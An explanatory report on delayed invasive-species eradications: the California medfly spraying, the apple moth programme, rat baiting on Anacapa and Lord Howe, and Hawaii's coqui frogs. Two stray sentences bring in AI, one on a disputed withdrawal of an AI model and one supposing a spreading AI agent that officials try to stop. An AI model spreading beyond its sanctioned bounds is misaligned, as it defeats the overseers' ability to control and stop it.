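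The cities' lawyers also argued that the state could not spray malathion over residents without first preparing an environmental impact statement. Mitchell's *The Governor vs. the Fly* records that this dispute caused only a brief delay, because the state's Supreme Court let the spraying go ahead. Helicopters took off from a secret base in a cemetery in the early hours of 14 July.

The main delay began in December, when the state agriculture department gave way to the cities and to the doubts of its own advisers. Farmers and rival politicians blamed Brown for the outbreak, but his refusal lasted two days, and until July he had done little about the medfly except sign bills to pay for the campaign.

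By August, flies had turned up in the San Joaquin Valley, the centre of Californian farming, and again in Los Angeles County. The area and final cost in the table are Roe's figures, and Brown gave the $20 million figure in July 1981.

| Date | Area | Public spending so far |
|---|---|---|
| End of September 1980 | About 150 square miles infested | – |
| End of November 1980 | Over 200 square miles infested | – |
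| July 1981 | – | $20 million |
| September 1982 | Over 1,300 square miles sprayed | Over $100 million |

Growers lost perhaps another $40 million when other states and countries rejected their fruit. The Los Angeles Times reported that the delay cost the farm industry $100 million, but it gave no basis for the figure and may have confused it with the amount of public money spent.

The table overstates how far the fly spread, because helicopters sprayed a wide margin around each find. It also overstates the cost of waiting, since an aerial campaign in December would have cost money too. If the roughly $80 million spent after July 1981 was proportional to the area sprayed, treating the 200 square miles known to be infested in November 1980 would have cost about $12 million, and treating the whole 500-square-mile quarantine area about $30 million. By this rough estimate, the delay added $50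 million to $70 million.

Winter spraying probably would not have prevented the 1981 outbreak, despite later complaints from USDA officials that it would have. The bait kills adult flies and would not have reached pupae in the soil. Spraying in spring, as the adults emerged, had a better chance of stopping the outbreak while it was small. But in late April few flies were turning up, and a Stanford expert described the population as tiny and hardly able to reproduce.

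### Why the window stayed open

The state and federal governments declared the medfly eradicated on 21 September 1982. Roe cautions that nobody can prove aerial spraying achieved this, since the enlarged ground programme might also have worked. One university entomologist thought the empty traps had explanations other than eradication. Later catches suggest the campaign succeeded, or very nearly. By early 1992, medflies had been found again in only one of the about 30 cities in the Santa Clara outbreak, Mountain View.

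Eradication was still possible after the delay, mainly because aerial spraying could be expanded quickly. It reached every garden, even without the owner's permission. This avoided the problem that protected grey squirrels in Italy and diseased citrus trees in Miami, but it was also why so many people objected. After the federal government threatened the state's fruit trade, the project received money and aircraft and could spray more than 1,300 square miles a week.

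Officials concluded that they should act faster. In June 1982, a trap in Stockton caught a single medfly, and aircraft sprayed nine square miles two days later, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *California orders spraying after fruit fly discovery* (1982). In August 1989, spraying began within five days of a find near Dodger Stadium in Los Angeles. Jerry Scribner, who had directed the 1981 project, said that this speed left people little time to organise against the spraying.

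Acting quickly also had a drawback. By December 1989 the fly had spread across much of the Los Angeles area. In the Los Angeles Times article *Scientist Says Early State Medfly Attack May Have Lost War*, Roy Cunningham, the USDA scientist who led the advisory panel, argues that early aerial spraying may have hidden the true size of the infestation and made officials overconfident. A few more days of trapping might have shown them how large an area they needed to treat.

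Releasing sterile flies, the method the objectors preferred, has since become part of the normal response. When two female medflies turned up in Santa Clara County in August 2025, the state quarantined 109 square miles and planned to release 21 million sterile males a week for four to six months (KALW, *Santa Clara County quarantining for medflies*, 2025). This does not show that sterile flies alone could have worked in 1981, when the outbreak was much larger and the project could not reliably check the flies' quality.

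### Health studies of the malathion spraying

The state health department estimated beforehand that the spraying would give an exposed infant about a one-in-a-million chance of developing cancer. Some of the department's staff doubted the estimation method, and critics said it assumed too few sprayings. Parts of the state eventually received as many as 20 weekly doses. The University of California Cooperative Extension judged the cancer risk insignificant but warned that a low-flying aircraft might crash in a city. Accidents connected with the aerial programme killed several people.

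The first health checks found no sign of widespread illness. Asthma cases at a large county hospital's emergency department rose no more than injuries unrelated to the spraying did. In a telephone survey by the health department, the share of people in a sprayed area who complained of anxiety fell from 14 percent before the spraying to 6.5 percent afterwards. These checks could detect only immediate effects, and the survey's 60 interviews could easily miss a rare one.

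Thomas, Petitt and colleagues (1992), in *Reproductive Outcomes in Relation to Malathion Spraying*, examined a more serious fear, that spraying harmed pregnancies. From a group of 7,450 pregnancies, they compared 933 women who had had a miscarriage, a stillbirth or another bad outcome with 1,000 who had not. They matched the women's addresses to the flight paths week by week. They found no important link with miscarriage, stillbirth, poor growth in the womb or most birth defects. However, exposure in the middle three months of pregnancy was linked to 2.6 times the odds of digestive tract defects. That result rests on 13 cases that did not all have the same diagnosis, and a study that tests many outcomes will often find one such link by chance. The Los Angeles Times article *Drops of Mistrust Cloud Malathion Spray*, probably describing the same research before publication, reported that the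 research had not ruled out birth defects.

Judging by the studies, the spraying is unlikely to have caused serious short-term harm to large numbers of people, but nobody has ruled out chronic illness. Most residents seem to have accepted the risk. In a survey of 126 people in one sprayed town, 81 percent agreed with the spraying, though 64 percent had stayed indoors to avoid it. The interviews took place after the spraying began, when people had seen that their neighbours were not falling ill, so they may not reflect opinion in December 1980. Campaigns that drop rat bait on islands from the air have met similar fears of poisoning.

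### The apple moth emergency

The light brown apple moth comes from Australia, and its caterpillars feed on the leaves and fruit of many plants. In early 2007 a retired entomologist identified one in his garden in Berkeley. That May the USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) restricted the movement of plants from the affected counties. The state legislature passed an emergency law calling the moth an "imminent danger" and estimating that it could do at least $133 million in damage to four crops alone. The state agriculture department warned that the cost could reach billions of dollars a year.

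Ten scientists advising the USDA recommended eradication, mainly by mating disruption. Aircraft would spray a synthetic version of the scent that female moths give off, so males could not find them. The plan covered about 450,000 acres in northern California, with monthly spraying for nine months of the year over five to seven years, or 45 to 63 treatments in each place. The state intended to spray in the regions around San Francisco and Monterey Bay, where 8 to 10 million people lived.

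The most detailed history of the programme, *Failure by design* (Carey, Harder and colleagues, 2022), comes from its opponents. They include two entomologists who had asked the federal government to abandon eradication and a botanist whose work the state's restrictions had harmed. *Failure by design* reports that aircraft sprayed parts of Monterey and Santa Cruz counties and that more than 600 complaints of illness followed, including one about a healthy infant who nearly died of breathing trouble. The complaints justified an investigation, but they cannot show how many illnesses the spray caused, because some people in any large population fall ill in a given week. The surveys after the malathion spraying were more informative because they compared illness before and after spraying, or inside and outside the sprayed area.

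Opponents collected 30,000 signatures, 32 local governments passed resolutions against the programme, and five lawsuits followed. In 2008, a series of court rulings led the state to postpone further spraying and then abandon aerial treatment. The state had relied on its emergency declaration to skip an environmental review, and a court ordered it to prepare one. Workers continued to hang plastic ties containing the scent on plants.

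Greenhouse Management's *Environmental impact report released on light brown apple moth control program* reports that the state's review found harm to people or the environment unlikely, and that private pesticide use could do more damage if the programme ended. The review named eradication as the goal but also covered long-term control. Carey and colleagues write that the state changed the goal to control between the draft and the final version, without asking the public or analysing the effects of an indefinite programme. An appeal court later ruled against the state, partly for that reason, and the state had to void the review and stop all treatment. The objection had merit, because a treatment that is safe for five years may not be safe or worthwhile if it never ends.

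### Testing the critics' claims

In 2009 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined APHIS's reasons for rejecting two petitions to downgrade the moth. It concluded that APHIS had the legal authority to regulate the moth, because the law sets no minimum for expected damage, but it found serious faults in APHIS's scientific and economic reasoning.

- **Range.** APHIS's map gave almost the whole southern United States a 100 percent probability of invasion. The model behind it ignored extreme heat, which limits the moth. In the economic analysis, one suitable square of 10 by 10 kilometres was enough to put an entire county at risk.
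- **Crop damage.** Estimates of the lost harvest varied between sections without explanation. APHIS also counted crops such as almonds without evidence that the moth was likely to harm them.
- **Trade.** A figure of $9 billion in possible losses came from an extreme and presumably unlikely set of trade restrictions.

The critics' claim that officials had overstated the threat has held up well. APHIS reviewed its analysis after the committee's report but reached the same conclusion, according to Nursery Management's *APHIS issues draft response to light brown apple moth request*. In March 2010 it invited comments on that decision in its *Notice of Availability of a Draft Response to Petitions for the Reclassification*. It did not lift the federal quarantine until 17 December 2021, when it also reclassified the moth as a pest that needs no quarantine. APHIS said the moth had done less crop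 damage than the agency first expected, and that growers' ordinary pest control worked against it. In September 2022 the state agriculture department invited comments on repealing its remaining restrictions, for much the same reasons.

APHIS conceded only that the moth did less damage than expected, while Carey and colleagues say there is no evidence that it did any economic damage. The moth could have done somewhat more damage without any control, because growers were spraying against similar caterpillars and the quarantines may have slowed its spread. But losses came nowhere near the predicted billions of dollars a year, even though aerial spraying had stopped within months.

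The critics' other claim, that eradication was impossible, is probably right but harder to prove. Carey and colleagues argue that the 2021 announcement confirmed it, but the passage they quote is about damage, not feasibility. The spraying didn't test the claim either, because it ended after the first few treatments. The University of Florida (UF/IFAS) guide *Light Brown Apple Moth*, which uses 2017 data, reports successful eradication in some Californian counties, but a small outlying population is much easier to clear than the main one.

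The main population was a very poor target for eradication. Carey and colleagues put its range at 2 million acres of towns, farmland and wild country, more than four times the area the state planned to spray, so other methods would have had to eliminate the moth everywhere else. They also say there was no evidence that the scent could eradicate such a moth even from a small area. The moth may have been in California for years before 2007. APHIS cited earlier surveys that had not found it, but the committee pointed out that those surveys left out San Francisco and Santa Cruz, the two places from which it seemed to be spreading. The committee also doubted that the programme had either early detection or public support, two of the most important conditions for success.

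The courts therefore probably prevented years of futile spraying against an insect that did not justify the effort. They did so by enforcing the requirement for a review, without deciding that the moth was harmless. The critics estimate that the programme still cost $100 million to $200 million over 14 years. Some of the burden on nurseries came from the quarantine itself.

### What emergency exemptions save and what they remove

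California's environmental law normally requires an agency to publish a draft study of a project's effects and alternatives, and to answer public comments, before approving the project. An emergency exemption lets the agency act first. Federal law has a similar exemption for pesticides. In 2007 the Environmental Protection Agency considered an emergency exemption for the apple moth spray and waived the usual public comment period, saying there was too little time.

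Such a shortcut can help a great deal when a pest is spreading fast and officials have good evidence that it is dangerous. The medfly's known range in Santa Clara County grew by about a third from the end of September to the end of November 1980. By July 1981 officials had to decide quickly, and even a few months of review could have let the fly reach many more farms. Other states and countries were also ready to reject Californian fruit, regardless of how much damage the fly did.

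There was much less reason to hurry against the apple moth. Eradication was supposed to take at least five years, so a review lasting several months would have added relatively little time. Outsiders could also have used it to find mistakes before spraying began. Two state agencies had noted that the federal safety review dealt mainly with scent dispensers and spraying over farmland, and that this would be one of the first uses of the product over a densely populated area. Harder and a nursery owner travelled to New Zealand, where the moth had long been established, and reported that growers there kept it under control. The state agriculture department dismissed their report as unfounded. A formal review would have required the department to respond to it before approving the programme.

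Officials who act quickly must often rely on estimates that nobody outside their agency has checked. Critics have also disputed the grounds for the order to withdraw the AI model Claude Fable 5. A programme can also become hard to stop once it starts. By the time doubts about the apple moth programme grew, the state had hired staff, leased aircraft and bought hundreds of barrels of pesticide. Several of the scientific advisers held research grants that depended on the programme.

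An agency can act immediately and still consult the public. The National Academies' committee described a federal procedure for this, the interim rule, which takes effect at once and is revised after the agency collects comments. APHIS could have used one for the 2007 quarantine, but it issued and amended its orders without ever inviting formal comment. Carey and colleagues also recommend that every emergency programme begin with set dates for re-evaluation and conditions for ending it. Before the medfly spraying began, the project's managers and scientific advisers had similarly agreed what kind of trap catches would justify treatment from the air, but the apple moth programme had no such criteria.

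## Rat poison on Anacapa and Lord Howe islands

Black rats had lived for more than 60 years on Anacapa, a small island in a Californian national park, and on Lord Howe Island, off eastern Australia, before anyone tried to eradicate them. Officials dropped poison bait from helicopters on both islands despite local objections. A judge settled the Anacapa dispute within weeks, but baiting on Lord Howe began 18 years after the first feasibility study, partly because many islanders opposed it.

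Both eradications succeeded. The delays harmed native wildlife, but eradication remained possible because both rat populations were isolated and could not spread. Most of the evidence comes from people who worked on the two projects, although the Lord Howe team is frank about its mistakes.

### How brodifacoum works

Both projects used brodifacoum, an anticoagulant, or poison that stops blood from clotting. It prevents the liver from recycling vitamin K, which the body needs to make working clotting proteins. A poisoned rat usually dies of internal bleeding within 3 to 10 days. *Eradication of Black Rats from Anacapa Island* (Howald, Faulkner and colleagues, 2005) explains that a single meal can kill, and that the delay is useful because the rat doesn't feel ill soon enough to learn to avoid the bait. Warfarin, an older anticoagulant, is weaker, and some rodent populations have become resistant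 to it.

Bait has to reach every rat's territory, because a few survivors can rebuild the population. On Anacapa, rats lived on crumbling cliffs up to 284 metres high, where nobody could spread bait by hand. Helicopters could drop bait on the cliffs, and the crew used satellite positioning to find any gaps in coverage.

Brodifacoum also kills other mammals and birds. Seed-eating birds may swallow the pellets, and owls and hawks may eat poisoned rodents. Insects can eat the bait without apparent harm. Nixon and Harper (2025), in *Lord Howe Island Rodent Eradication Project*, cite a health assessment's estimate that a small child would have to eat about 200 two-gram pellets at once to receive a fatal dose. Parents on Lord Howe still worried about pellets lying where children and dogs played.

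### The Anacapa lawsuit

Anacapa consists of three islets totaling 296 hectares. Its rats ate the eggs of seabirds, including those of the rare Xantus's murrelet. The National Park Service had tried warfarin and traps on one islet but gave up because the work would never have ended. In 1996 it hired a charity, Island Conservation, to study eradication. The Park Service then completed a full environmental review, approved the plan in November 2000 and obtained a three-year registration for the bait in December.

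In autumn 2001 the national animal-rights organisation Fund for Animals, a local group and two residents of Santa Barbara sued in a federal court in Washington. They objected to killing rats as well as other animals, but their strongest legal argument was that the Park Service lacked the permit that the Migratory Bird Treaty Act requires for killing migratory birds. The Fish and Wildlife Service, which issues the permits, did not think accidental deaths required one. After the suit began, the Park Service applied anyway and received a permit because the eradication would benefit seabirds.

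The government agreed to wait a month for a ruling. On 29 November 2001 Judge Ellen Segal Huvelle refused to grant a preliminary injunction. She found the plaintiffs' case too weak and noted that the only courts to have ruled on the question had held that federal agencies do not break the act by killing birds unintentionally. Helicopters dropped bait on East Anacapa in December and on the other two islets in November 2002.

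A slightly longer case could have delayed the eradication by a whole year. Rats take bait most readily late in the dry season, roughly September to November, when food is short and they are not breeding. If the judge had not ruled until spring, the Park Service would probably have waited for the next autumn. That would have left barely enough time for both drops before the registration expired in December 2003.

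Some opponents acted before the court ruled. According to the Park Service's account in Animal People's *Puddicome v.s. National Park Service* (2003), two men landed from an inflatable boat in October 2001 and scattered at least five pounds of vitamin K pellets as an antidote. One of them, Robert Crawford, pleaded guilty and received a $200 fine and two years' probation. The other, Robert Puddicombe, had founded the local group that joined the lawsuit. *Obstacles to removing non-native species from a national park* (Dilsaver, 2023) reports that he was not convicted because the witness could not tell which man had spread the pellets. The pellets probably saved few rats, since the main poison drop was still two months away.

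### Rats, mice and birds on Anacapa

The team found no sign of rats in more than 21,000 trap nights after the drops, and by November 2004 Anacapa was officially free of them. The campaign cost about $1.8 million, including legal fees. Hatching success in murrelet nests rose from 42 to 80 percent, and the share of nests lost to predators fell from 52 to 7 percent.

Anacapa also has its own subspecies of deer mouse, which is as vulnerable to brodifacoum as the rats are. The team baited the islets in different years so that wild mice always survived somewhere, and it kept other mice in cages. The first bait drop killed all or nearly all the free mice on East Anacapa, and in April 2002 the team released 174 captive mice there. Before the second drop, it moved more than 1,000 mice to East Anacapa and caged over 700 more. The mouse population later recovered to its earlier level or higher.

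The plaintiffs were right that birds would die. Searchers identified 94 dead birds of 16 species, mostly seed-eating songbirds. Of the 63 that could be tested, 59 contained brodifacoum. The team had caught 37 of the 59 known birds of prey and released most of them on the mainland. Daily Nexus' *Environmentalists Criticize Rat Poison* (2002) describes the local criticism that followed the first drop.

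Howald and colleagues argue that the deaths made no significant difference to any species' population. This is convincing for common songbirds but less so for a subspecies of rufous-crowned sparrow that lives only on the Channel Islands. The team had left a 15-hectare refuge for it, where they used bait boxes instead of dropping bait from the air. Even so, sightings on West Anacapa fell by more than half within a month. Searchers found none on visits over the next three years, though bad weather hampered them, and a survey in 2008 found two pairs.

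The lawsuit led to a permit that the law may not have required. It probably did little for the animals, since the team had planned how to protect the mice before the ruling.

### Planning and opposition on Lord Howe

Lord Howe covers 1,455 hectares, and 445 people lived there permanently in 2021. Mice arrived in the 1860s, and rats came ashore in 1918 when a ship ran aground. Biologists have linked the rats to the extinction of five native bird species, 13 invertebrates and two plants. Islanders fought the rats for about a century with guns, dogs, bounties and poison.

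A 1999 review recommended continuing to control the rats because the settlement, its food supplies and the steep mountains would make eradication difficult. A 2001 feasibility study concluded that eradication was technically possible. The Lord Howe Island Board, the state agency that runs the island, accepted the idea in principle. In 2003, consultants estimated that eradication would cost at least A$813,000 and that savings on rat control and larger palm seed harvests would repay this within about four years.

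When the Board published a draft plan in 2009, it received 83 submissions. All 39 opposing submissions came from residents, organisations acting for them or people with strong links to the island. Thirty-seven supported the plan, at least in principle, but only 15 of those came from the island. The most common concern was harm to other wildlife, followed by human health, the need for more consultation, and tourism. Some objectors called the plan an experiment. Supporters pointed to the damage rats did and the benefits for native species.

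The federal and state governments provided A$9 million in 2012, but the Board suspended the project in early 2014 because residents were so divided. Consultants then spent months talking to them. In May 2015 the Board surveyed everyone on the electoral roll. Of those who replied, 91 percent agreed that the island needed to deal with its rodents, but only 52 percent preferred planning an eradication to expanding the existing control, a majority of about eight votes among the 204 people who answered that question.

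The Board went ahead with planning but agreed to a second health assessment because some residents did not consider the first independent. The state's Chief Scientist ran it, and two residents helped define its scope and assess the bids. It concluded in 2017 that the baiting should not harm anyone's health, but some residents still did not accept this.

### Permits and access to homes

The Board made its final decision in September 2017 and hoped to bait the following winter, but staff had barely started on the permits. The national pesticide regulator was moving to another city and had lost many of its scientists, so its approval came late. After a challenge in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the Board lost the permit and had to apply again.

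The tribunal challenge was only one reason the baiting slipped to 2019. In a 2018 newsletter, the Lord Howe Island Board said it could not plan the final logistics without the permit. Nixon and Harper put more weight on the many households that had not yet agreed to let staff in. The newly elected Board also could not meet until March 2018, and by then it was too late to order the bait and equipment.

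Access was essential because staff had to place bait inside homes and roof spaces. A manager negotiated a separate plan with each leaseholder, and by September 2018, 121 of the 125 had agreed. The Board had spent two years obtaining an order under biosecurity law that would have allowed entry without consent. The remaining leaseholders agreed before anyone used it, though the threat may have influenced them. Some leaseholders would admit only certain people at certain times, so planners telephoned before each visit. Visits took place every 8 to 12 days.

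These arrangements were expensive. Many residents refused to let the team scatter pellets by hand on their land, and the operations manager feared that the original mix of methods would leave gaps. The team therefore used bait stations, boxes that hold the poison, throughout the settlement. It put about 19,000 stations outdoors, instead of the 5,000 first proposed, and 4,300 indoors. Some owners also kept their cattle on the island, so workers built 2,600 plywood covers to stop the animals trampling the boxes. The ground operation cost 7.5 times the original estimate, and the whole project cost more than A$15 million.

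### The baiting and the rats of 2021

In June and July 2019 helicopters spread 47 tonnes of bait over the forests and mountains in two rounds. Earlier trials with harmless pellets had shown that two native birds, the flightless Lord Howe woodhen and the crow-like currawong, were at particular risk. Taronga Zoo, which had tested captive care on the island in 2013, held 220 woodhens and 129 currawongs in pens, about 90 percent of the woodhens and half of the currawongs. Three woodhens died, including one that had eaten bait before its capture, and vets put down four currawongs because of a fungal disease. The keepers released the rest in stages once the bait had gone.

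Nobody reported a poisoned person or pet. Laboratories did find traces of brodifacoum in fish, mostly in the livers, so the residents who worried about the sea had some reason to. The amounts were within the safety limit, but until June 2024 the authorities advised people not to eat the livers of fish caught near the shore. The Board had taken too few samples beforehand to show how much of the poison came from the eradication and how much from older baiting.

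In April 2021, a few months before the usual two-year waiting period ended, the island team caught a male rat and a pregnant female. The team responded with ground bait, detection dogs and cameras, and had caught 96 rats by August, all in the settlement, according to ACAP's *Australia’s Lord Howe Island is declared free of introduced rats and mice* (2023). The rats may have descended from survivors or arrived with cargo. *The Lord Howe Island Rodent Eradication* (Harper, Pahor and colleagues, 2023) reports that a small proportion of rats seemed to avoid bait stations, the method most residents preferred.

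A search in July 2023 found no live rodents, and independent experts from New Zealand confirmed the result, according to the Lord Howe Island Board's *Checkpoint program 2023*. In a later summary of the project's lessons, the Board (2025) says rodents are almost certainly gone.

### Whether consultation made the eradication possible

| | Anacapa | Lord Howe |
|---|---|---|
| People on the island | Park staff and campers | 445 residents, up to 400 tourists |
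| From start of feasibility study to main baiting | 5 years | 18 years |
| How the dispute ended | Judge refused an injunction | Every leaseholder agreed to a plan |
| Total cost | About US$1.8 million | Over A$15 million |

National Geographic argues that the main difficulty on inhabited islands is political, because people have to agree to an eradication and help carry it out. A court victory would not have been enough on Lord Howe, because staff needed to enter homes repeatedly for months, and a few locked houses could have sheltered enough rats to undo the work. Legal force might have got staff inside, but using it in such a small community would probably have hardened the opposition, so negotiating with households was probably necessary. Hiring 63 islanders, more than a fifth of the working-age population, also helped because residents trusted people they knew.

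It is much less clear that the project needed 18 years. The Board's 2008 communication strategy was mainly a plan to inform residents, and the staff and the message kept changing. A team member reportedly promised that nothing would happen without unanimous support, which made later talks harder. Much of the time was spent on trials, funding and permits rather than consultation, and most of the access agreements came from about two years of individual negotiation. Harper and colleagues recommend that communities lead future projects, which they expect to take several years. With better consultation from the start, Lord Howe might have reached the same result much earlier.

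In a voluntary survey in 2024, 78 percent of respondents supported eradicating rodents, but only 52 percent were satisfied with how the Board had managed the project. Some of that support may be due to the project's success, so the survey does not show that most people would have supported it in 2009.

New Zealand's dispute over 1080 (sodium fluoroacetate), a poison used against possums, rats and stoats, has lasted longer. Palmer interviewed 59 people and held detailed discussions with 17 more for *Predator Free 2050*, a study for the government company of that name. Māori and hunters seemed especially likely to worry about 1080, and hunters feared for game animals and their dogs. Some participants thought opponents differed in their values rather than rejecting the science. They regarded brodifacoum as riskier than 1080 for animals and the environment, yet the public disliked it less, so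 the strength of opposition to a poison is a poor guide to its danger. Participants disagreed about forcing landowners to cooperate, though some were more comfortable with it where a clear majority was in favour, such as 75 percent, which is well above Lord Howe's 52 percent. The interviews show the range of objections but not how common each one is.

### What the delays cost

Rats had reached plague numbers on Lord Howe within two years of their arrival, so they could not spread much further between 2001 and 2019, but they harmed native species throughout. Breeding success among black-winged petrels had been as low as 2.5 percent and reached 67 percent within a year of the eradication. Woodhens increased from fewer than 500 to at least 1,638, according to Lord Howe Island Signal's *Back from the Brink* (2025). Scimex's *Lord Howe Island plants likely to recover now feral rats are gone* (2026)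 describes a study in which rats had heavily damaged the seeds and fruits of 21 of 27 native plants. A cockroach and several snails that biologists had thought extinct on the main island reappeared after the baiting, but other small populations may not have survived the delay.

During the delay, the Board still used about five tonnes of another rat poison a year on the island, until it stopped in 2016 to prepare for the eradication. At that rate, it would have spread about 75 tonnes between 2001 and 2016, compared with the 47 tonnes of brodifacoum bait dropped from the air in 2019.

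Other removals in the same Californian park also survived legal challenges. Dilsaver recounts that a lawsuit held up the removal of feral horses from Santa Cruz Island until an appeal court rejected it in September 1998. Courts also dismissed suits against killing about 6,000 feral pigs there, and hunters finished in 18 months, less than a quarter of the expected time. Poisoning Argentine ants on the same island provoked almost no opposition.

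A long delay can still endanger the eradication of a closed population. Lord Howe's budget dated from 2009, and later delays nearly used up the money and almost ended the project. Residents also kept using brodifacoum around their homes. Some of Palmer's participants feared that such overuse makes pests harder to eradicate. If Lord Howe's rats or mice had become resistant, the eradication could have failed even if helicopters had baited every hectare.

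## Coqui frogs in Hawaii

The coqui is a thumb-sized tree frog from Puerto Rico that reached Hawaii in potted plants around 1988. Males call through the night at 80 to 90 decibels, about as loud as a lawnmower. Biologists knew of eight populations in the state in 1998 and more than 250 in 2001. The delay in killing the frogs came mainly from a lack of money and unclear authority. No court ordered anyone to stop.

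Fred Kraus of the state's Department of Land and Natural Resources and Earl Campbell of the USDA were two of the biologists who raised the alarm. In a 2002 paper in *Biological Invasions*, they called the frogs "a formerly eradicable problem". In *Neotropical frogs in Hawaii*, Campbell and Kraus (2002) attribute the failure first to a lack of ways to control the frogs, and then to a lack of funding, unclear jurisdiction and "bureaucratic inertia". Both worked for agencies they were criticising, which makes the criticism more credible. But Campbell had led the search for a chemical to control the frogs, so he had some reason to stress how hard it was to find one.

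### From eight populations to hundreds

The figures in the table come mainly from Beard and Pitt (2012), in *Eleutherodactylus coqui Thomas (Caribbean tree frog)*, a review of the invasion.

| Date | Step | Known extent |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Research on control methods begins | 5 populations on Hawaii Island, 3 on Maui |
| September 2001 | State designates the coqui a pest; federal regulators approve caffeine for one year | Over 200 on Hawaii Island, 36 on Maui, 14 on Oahu, 2 on Kauai |
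| Late 2002 | Citric acid under consideration | – |
| April 2005 | Federal regulators approve hydrated lime for three years | – |
| 2006 | Legislature provides $2 million | About 6,900 acres on Hawaii Island |
| 2008 | Approval of lime ends | At least 62,000 acres on Hawaii Island |

A thirtyfold increase in three years means the number of populations doubled about every seven months. Better searching must explain part of this, but the frogs also breed quickly. A female lays about 1,400 eggs a year, which hatch into tiny frogs without a tadpole stage, and the young mature in about eight months. Nurseries carried frogs and eggs to new places in their plants. The ninefold growth in area between 2006 and 2008 also seems too fast to be entirely real.

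### Why the agencies held back

The Hawaii Department of Agriculture inspected plants moving between islands, but it could not force nurseries to treat infested plants until its board designated the coqui a pest. The board did so on 27 September 2001, three years after biologists warned about the frog. According to the department's *Statewide Efforts to Eradicate and Control the Coqui Frog and Future Outlook* (2007), the legal definition of a pest includes species that harm native wildlife as well as crops. The department therefore probably had enough legal power to act earlier.

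Campbell and Kraus offer a practical reason for the department's caution. It would have had to restrict a major industry, with sales of $83.4 million in 2000, before growers had a cheap way to rid their plants of frogs. Nobody tested hot water as a treatment until late 2000. Even after the designation, the rule covered only shipments between islands, so nurseries could still spread frogs within an island.

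The land department managed more than 800,000 acres of public land, but the first infestations were mostly in and around private nurseries. The USDA had staff in Hawaii who studied damage by wildlife, but its emergency system was built for other species. According to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Actions Towards Reducing the High Impacts of Invasive Species*, the USDA has a rapid-response framework and dedicated money for serious new pests of farms and forests, but nothing similar exists for species outside that group. That was the situation in 2024, and there is little reason to think it was better in 1998. Officials trying to stop a spreading AI agent could also find gaps between agencies' powers.

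Some officials may also have doubted that a frog was a serious pest, though there is little direct evidence of this. People had deliberately released several earlier frog species in Hawaii to eat insects (Kraus, Campbell and colleagues, 1999, *Eleutherodactylus frog introductions to Hawaii*), so a new one may not have looked like an emergency.

The Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Pesky alien* (2000) reports that the search for a chemical began with a grant of only $60,000, which a coalition of businesses and government agencies obtained after frogs began to disturb resorts on Maui. Campbell and two assistants started work that December. They screened 35 products and found that a caffeine solution killed all 20 frogs in a laboratory test. In field trials, one spraying with a 2 percent solution left no detectable frogs in the treated plots.

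The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave caffeine a one-year emergency approval on the same day that the state designated the frog a pest. The approval required users to monitor soil, groundwater and effects on other species. Few people used caffeine, because it was expensive and the reporting rules were burdensome. The EPA never approved it for wider use, mainly because of concerns about human health. By December 2002, according to the blog post *Just a Hop, Skip and a Jump Away* (2002), people in Hawaii were considering citric acid instead.

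Citric acid is a common food additive that federal rules class as a minimum-risk pesticide, so crews can spray it without special permission. It kills frogs and eggs on contact but can scorch plants. Lime cost a tenth as much or less, but it is caustic and leaves a white residue. Crews lacked a suitable chemical early on partly because research funding was slow. With a larger research programme in 1998, they might have been using citric acid before the frogs had spread so widely.

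Funding remained short after researchers had found workable methods. In 2001, staff of the USDA and the state agriculture department wrote a plan to control or eradicate the frogs, and Campbell and Kraus thought funding it was the most realistic way forward. The legislature provided $2 million five years later, then cut the annual sum to $800,000 in 2007, $400,000 in 2008 and $100,000 in 2009. Beard and Pitt cite estimates that adequate work on all four infested islands would have cost about $2.3 million a year. Counties and federal agencies also contributed, but crews on Hawaii Island treated only about 360 acres in 2009, well under 1 percent of the infested area.

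### Whether early action would have worked

The chance to eradicate the frogs from Hawaii Island seems to have passed between 1998 and 2001. In August 2000 the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2000) quoted Kraus: "People were warned of the frog problem two years ago and did nothing." By 2002 he and Campbell considered eradication there unrealistic.

Even without an approved chemical, crews in 1998 could have caught frogs by hand, which can eliminate a very small population, and removed their shelter by clearing vegetation or destroying infested plants. But the frogs had already been in Hawaii for about ten years, and one nursery site held more than two per square metre. Only adult males call, so searchers could easily have missed females and young frogs. Prompt work would probably have cleared some of the eight populations, but hand capture alone is less likely to have cleared them all.

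A quarantine on nursery plants would have made more difference, because it would have slowed the frogs' spread to new sites while researchers looked for a chemical. The agencies' delay is therefore a likely cause of the failure on Hawaii Island, and a stronger one than the prosecutions were in Italy's squirrel and olive tree cases. Late detection and the lack of a proven method also contributed.

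### Residents who liked the frogs

Some residents enjoyed the frogs' call or objected to killing animals, and others opposed spraying chemicals and cutting vegetation. The best-known group, the Coqui Hawaiian Integration and Reeducation Project (CHIRP), was led by Sydney Ross Singer and kept a 30-hectare sanctuary on Hawaii Island. Frogs Are Green, an advocacy blog, argues that the chirping helps people sleep and that the state has vilified the frog. Some people also campaigned to ship the frogs back to Puerto Rico, where they are an unofficial national symbol.

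Supporters also said the frogs ate insect pests. Environment Hawaiʻi's *More Than a Noisy Nuisance, Coqui Are Eyed as Threat* quotes a scientist named Mautz, who had examined many coqui stomachs and found that they rarely contained mosquitoes.

The supporters had a better case on ecological damage. Biologists had feared that the frogs would eat native insects and become food for the rats and mongooses that prey on native birds. Later studies found that coquis ate mostly non-native ants and other small invertebrates, and that rats and mongooses rarely ate coquis. However, the frogs also eat invertebrates from groups that include native species, and their droppings enrich the soil, which may help invasive plants. Their noise also lowers property values, by one estimate a loss of $7.6 million on Hawaii Island.

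Opponents of eradication had some practical effect. A few people released frogs on purpose, some to show that the species was too widespread to eradicate. Others had different motives, and one resident told the *Star-Bulletin* that men angry with their girlfriends threw frogs into the women's gardens. Beard and Pitt record releases in parks and on private land, but they identify nursery plants as the main early route, so the frogs would probably have spread across Hawaii Island even if no one had opposed eradication.

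Public support for control was also strong. By 2007 Hawaii County had given small grants to 79 community groups, and it lent out sprayers for free. Opposition delayed the response much less than the lack of money, rules and methods did.

### Four islands compared

The state began a major campaign around 2005, when the frogs occupied very different areas on the four islands.

| Island | Extent around 2006 | Outcome reported in 2012 |
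|---|---|---|
| Oahu | 11 to 15 acres at Wahiawa, plus a few nurseries | No known breeding populations |
| Kauai | 15 acres | A small remnant |
| Maui | At least 12 populations, the largest in Maliko Gulch | 7 cleared, 6 reduced, gulch still infested |
| Hawaii Island | About 6,900 acres | Established across most of the east |

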